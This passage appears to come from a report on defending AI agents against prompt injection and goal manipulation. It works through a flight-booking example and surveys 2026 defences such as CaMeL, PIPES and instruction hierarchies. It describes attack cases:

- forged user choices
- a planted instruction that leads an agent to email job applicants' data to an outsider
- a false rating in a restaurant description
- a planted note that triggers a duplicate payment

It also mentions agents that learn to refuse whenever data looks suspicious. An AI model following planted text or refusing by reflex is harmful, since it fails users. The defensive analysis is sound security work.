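| 3 | 0.98 | Fast | Middling | Middling |
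| 4 | Over 0.99 | Fast | Fast | Middling |

The attacker needs only one more forgery to defeat the blend than to defeat the expected-reward rule. The blend takes the probabilities as given, so it protects against honest uncertainty much better than against false confidence. Under the worst-case rule, the agent never buys the fast ticket, even for a user who wants it, and it books the middling flight even when nobody is attacking. If the agent caps the source's evidence at a factor of 10, it never buys the fast ticket on that evidence under any of the rules. Capping the evidence therefore works better here than changing the decision rule.

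### When to ask the principal

The agent can also ask the user which goal is right. Suppose it has to choose between an ordinary cheap flight and an ordinary fast one, each worth 1 if it fits the goal and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent doesn't ask, it does best to choose the flight that fits the more likely goal, and the expected value is that goal's probability. A truthful answer raises the value to 1, so the gain from asking equals the probability of the less likely goal. That gain is 0.10 at the start, 0.45 after one fast choice and 0.14 after two. If interrupting the user reduces the value by 0.2, the agent should ask only after the first fast choice.

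Higher stakes make asking worthwhile even when the agent is fairly confident. After two fast choices, it would buy the non-refundable ticket if the cheap flight were the only alternative. A truthful answer is worth 0.71 because it would remove a 14% chance of losing 5.

An attacker can also exploit the agent's willingness to ask questions. One forged choice raises the value of asking from 0.10 to 0.45, enough to trigger a question. If this happens before every booking, the user may start approving without reading. The cheap fare may also sell out while the agent waits, which benefits an airline that would rather sell the fast seat. A designer can reduce both problems by having the agent ask once about the goal instead of about each booking, and default to a safe choice, such as a refundable cheap fare, when nobody answers.

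The question also has to reach the principal. If an attacker controls the user's account, a reply through that account is only more feedback from a source whose influence is capped, so the agent should confirm an expensive purchase through a different channel.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, count how often an agent needs human approval in the tasks it completes. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, takes the security rules on its tools into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to endorse a source instead of approving each action, so endorsing an email that contains a ten-item to-do list can replace ten approvals. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than an earlier secure design.

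Kolluri and colleagues counted interventions when no attack was under way and assumed that people would approve the actions. The result therefore shows how often users are asked to intervene, but not whether they notice attacks. Endorsement may make attacks harder to notice. If an attacker adds one item to a genuine list, a single endorsement accepts the whole list, while separate approvals give the user a chance to spot the added item.

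Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, regard ambiguity as a more fundamental reason than danger for an agent to ask the user. If a user asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, even a perfect model cannot determine what that user considers urgent.

Stopping is a poor substitute for asking. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that agents trained only on whether a task succeeded can learn to halt or refuse whenever outside data looks suspicious. An attacker could then block the agent's work by planting suspicious text. Their training method instead judges individual words in the agent's reasoning and actions. On AgentDojo, attackers who kept revising their text succeeded against agents trained this way in 0% to 10% of cases, depending on the model, and the agents remained nearly as useful as undefended ones.

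### Deciding which channels may change the goal

A designer can also restrict which channels may change the inferred goal. In the probability model, a channel that may inform the agent only about facts has a likelihood ratio of 1 for every pair of goals. An airline's website can then change the agent's beliefs about prices and flight times, and so which flight it judges best, but it cannot change the odds of F against C. The table shows what such rules allow in the running example.

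| Channel | Most it can multiply the odds of F by | Largest L it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Airline sites, reviews and other web pages | 1 | 0.11 |
| Choices in the user's account | 10 | 1.1 |
| Choices in the account, confirmed by phone | 100 | 11 |

The last row assumes that each channel independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. A user who really wants the non-refundable ticket therefore has to make a phone call.

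Developers train language models to follow a cruder version of these rules. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions from the system, developer, user and tools by trust and resolves conflicts in that order. Training GPT-5-Mini on their dataset raised its average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. They note that such training is difficult partly because models can learn to refuse too often as a shortcut.

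*IH-Benchmark* (2026) reports that models robust to conflicts between the system and the user may still be vulnerable to conflicts between the user and text returned by a tool. This matters for agents because a stranger's text usually reaches them through a tool. A model can also rank the channels correctly and still fail to follow that ranking. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes work by Kariyappa and Suh that traces each failure to one of three steps: identifying the instructions, resolving the conflict or carrying out the result.

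*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains models on conflicts between whole tasks. For example, the system message is an instruction to wrap the user's message in XML tags, and the user's message is a request for a different operation on some text. The correct response is to wrap the request in the tags without carrying it out. On ordinary tasks without conflicts, the trained models scored about as well as the originals.

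Instruction hierarchies settle conflicts between instructions, but an agent that infers its goal can also learn from text that isn't an instruction. The planted tickets that praised quick refunds contained no instruction, so a model could follow the hierarchy perfectly and still learn the wrong goal from them. It could also mistake one channel for another when applying the hierarchy, since models often judge the source of a text by its wording.

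Recorded provenance does not rely on the model's judgement, because software outside the model tracks where each piece of data came from. In the system that Kolluri and colleagues build on, the software labels each piece of data and treats anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data as untrusted. Before a consequential action, it checks whether untrusted data influenced the decision, and if so, it blocks the action or asks for approval. Earlier studies found that fixed rules of this kind lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues consider that comparison unfair, because it gives the protected agent no human help and treats the unprotected one as if a person had approved all its actions.

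### Fixing the plan before reading anything untrusted

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools and surroundings. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to call.
2. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs.
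3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source of each value and can apply security rules before each tool call.

Text on a web page can affect the values in the program, but it cannot add a step.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that this protection can fail when several such agents work together. In the paper's example, one agent retrieves data containing a planted instruction from a database, and a coordinator pastes a summary into a request to a third agent. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user and emails job applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the record of where the text came from was lost as the text passed between them.

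Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, with the labels attached. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might.

CaMeL lowered the success rate on a benchmark of professional tasks shared among several agents by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating the channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

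CaMeL also doesn't fully protect an inferred goal, because untrusted data can still determine which planned branch the program takes. Suppose the booking agent's program is "If most past trips were fast, book a fast flight; otherwise, book a cheap one." An attacker who adds false trips to the record can change the booking without adding a step to the program. To protect the goal, the designer has to fix the plan in advance and also restrict which data can decide that branch.

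Tasks that cannot be planned in advance are a harder problem. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks in which the agent discovers some of the necessary steps along the way, such as logging in when a checkout page requires it. The table shows results for several defences with GPT-4o.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
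| None | Not applicable | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text for the model | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspected injections | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Checks changes to an initial plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan at the start | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL scored zero because all the chosen tasks require replanning. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do, which helps explain why fixed plans seemed to reduce usefulness so much less there. Designers should therefore count how many of their own agent's tasks need replanning before they rely on either figure. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, because the agents often stopped to do so. This excluded one of the main ways to combine safety with usefulness.

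DRIFT reduces task completion less with newer models. In a 2026 test on AgentDyn with Gemma 4 31B, the agent completed an average of 81.7% of tasks with DRIFT and 96.7% without a defence.

### Should the goal come only from the principal?

These results support two views of how to build an agent. On one view, the agent's goal should come only from the principal's channel, because a rule that keeps other text away from planning can give a guarantee, while a model's judgement cannot. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this view. It tested systems in which one model plans and another carries out the steps, and found that attacks on the planner were especially effective. The more useful configurations also tended to be more vulnerable. But the attackers could alter the system prompts or the messages between the models, which an ordinary web page cannot do. More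 useful systems are also not always more vulnerable. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 completed more tasks than GPT-4.1 (86.6% against 78.4%), while attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 36.1% against GPT-4.1.

The other view is that a useful agent has to learn from its environment. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a non-malicious error, such as an outdated software interface, can break a fixed plan. Someone debugging a program cannot list in advance every file the work will involve. Xiang and colleagues would let outside information prompt a new plan, but restrict the model that approves it. That model would receive a structured description of the proposed change, never the raw web page, and would check only whether the change is malicious. Ambiguous cases would go to a person. The proposal has no test results, and its safety depends on how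 well the structured description keeps out the attacker's influence.

The two views differ most clearly on tasks whose goal the agent can learn only from its environment. If a user says "Do what's on the list in Sam's email," an agent with a completely fixed plan cannot comply, because the list determines the steps. Under the stricter view, the agent can follow the list if the user endorses the email, which makes the list part of the principal's instructions. Under the other view, the agent can read the list and replan, with checks on each change. A sensible compromise is to treat the user's request as permission for ordinary items only. The agent could then book a listed refundable flight but would confirm a bank transfer with the user, because the possible loss is far greater than the email alone can justify.

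In games such as those in ARC-AGI-3, there is no email to endorse, because nobody states what counts as winning. The stricter view can still work if the agent treats "win" as the principal's goal and the winning condition as a fact about the game. This is reasonable because the agent can test the condition by playing, whereas only the shop can settle whether it values speed over accuracy. So the designer should require the principal's confirmation for any claim in outside text about what to aim for, unless the agent can check the claim without relying on whoever wrote the text.

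### False facts that leave the goal alone

Neither view solves the problem of false facts. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. One restaurant has a rating of 3.9, but its owner writes in a description field that the platform rates it 4.9. The agent orders there instead of from a rival with a genuine 4.5. The agent's goal has not changed, the owner's text contains no instruction, and the order would pass a check against the user's request. An agent following a fixed plan to pick the highest rating would make the same mistake if it used the false number.

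The PIPES defence screens each part of a tool's response before the agent sees it. It checks whether the part contains the kind of information it should, and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. For example, a restaurant may describe its food, but it has no authority to state the platform's rating. With Gemma 4 31B as the agent, PIPES reduced the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 2.3%. The agent's usefulness was 92.5% with the defence and 90.6% without it. The test was demanding because the attacker could see the defence's reasoning and had ten attempts, but the attacker could change only one part of one response.

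Another approach checks the action instead of the incoming text. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a planted note told an agent that an earlier refund had never arrived. The agent confirmed the order, amount and recipient against genuine records, then paid another $3,612.59. Blocking every action that depends on outside data would have stopped this payment, but also most legitimate ones. The paper's method traces the source of each part of a pending action and what prompted the decision to take it. On recorded runs, it blocked 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the others.

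Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that PIPES checks whether a source has the authority to make a claim, not whether the claim is true. If an airline's website understates how long one of its flights takes, the false time can pass the screening because it is plausible and comes from the expected source. A booking agent that correctly believes its user wants fast flights would then book that airline's slower flight, unless it checked the time against an independent timetable.
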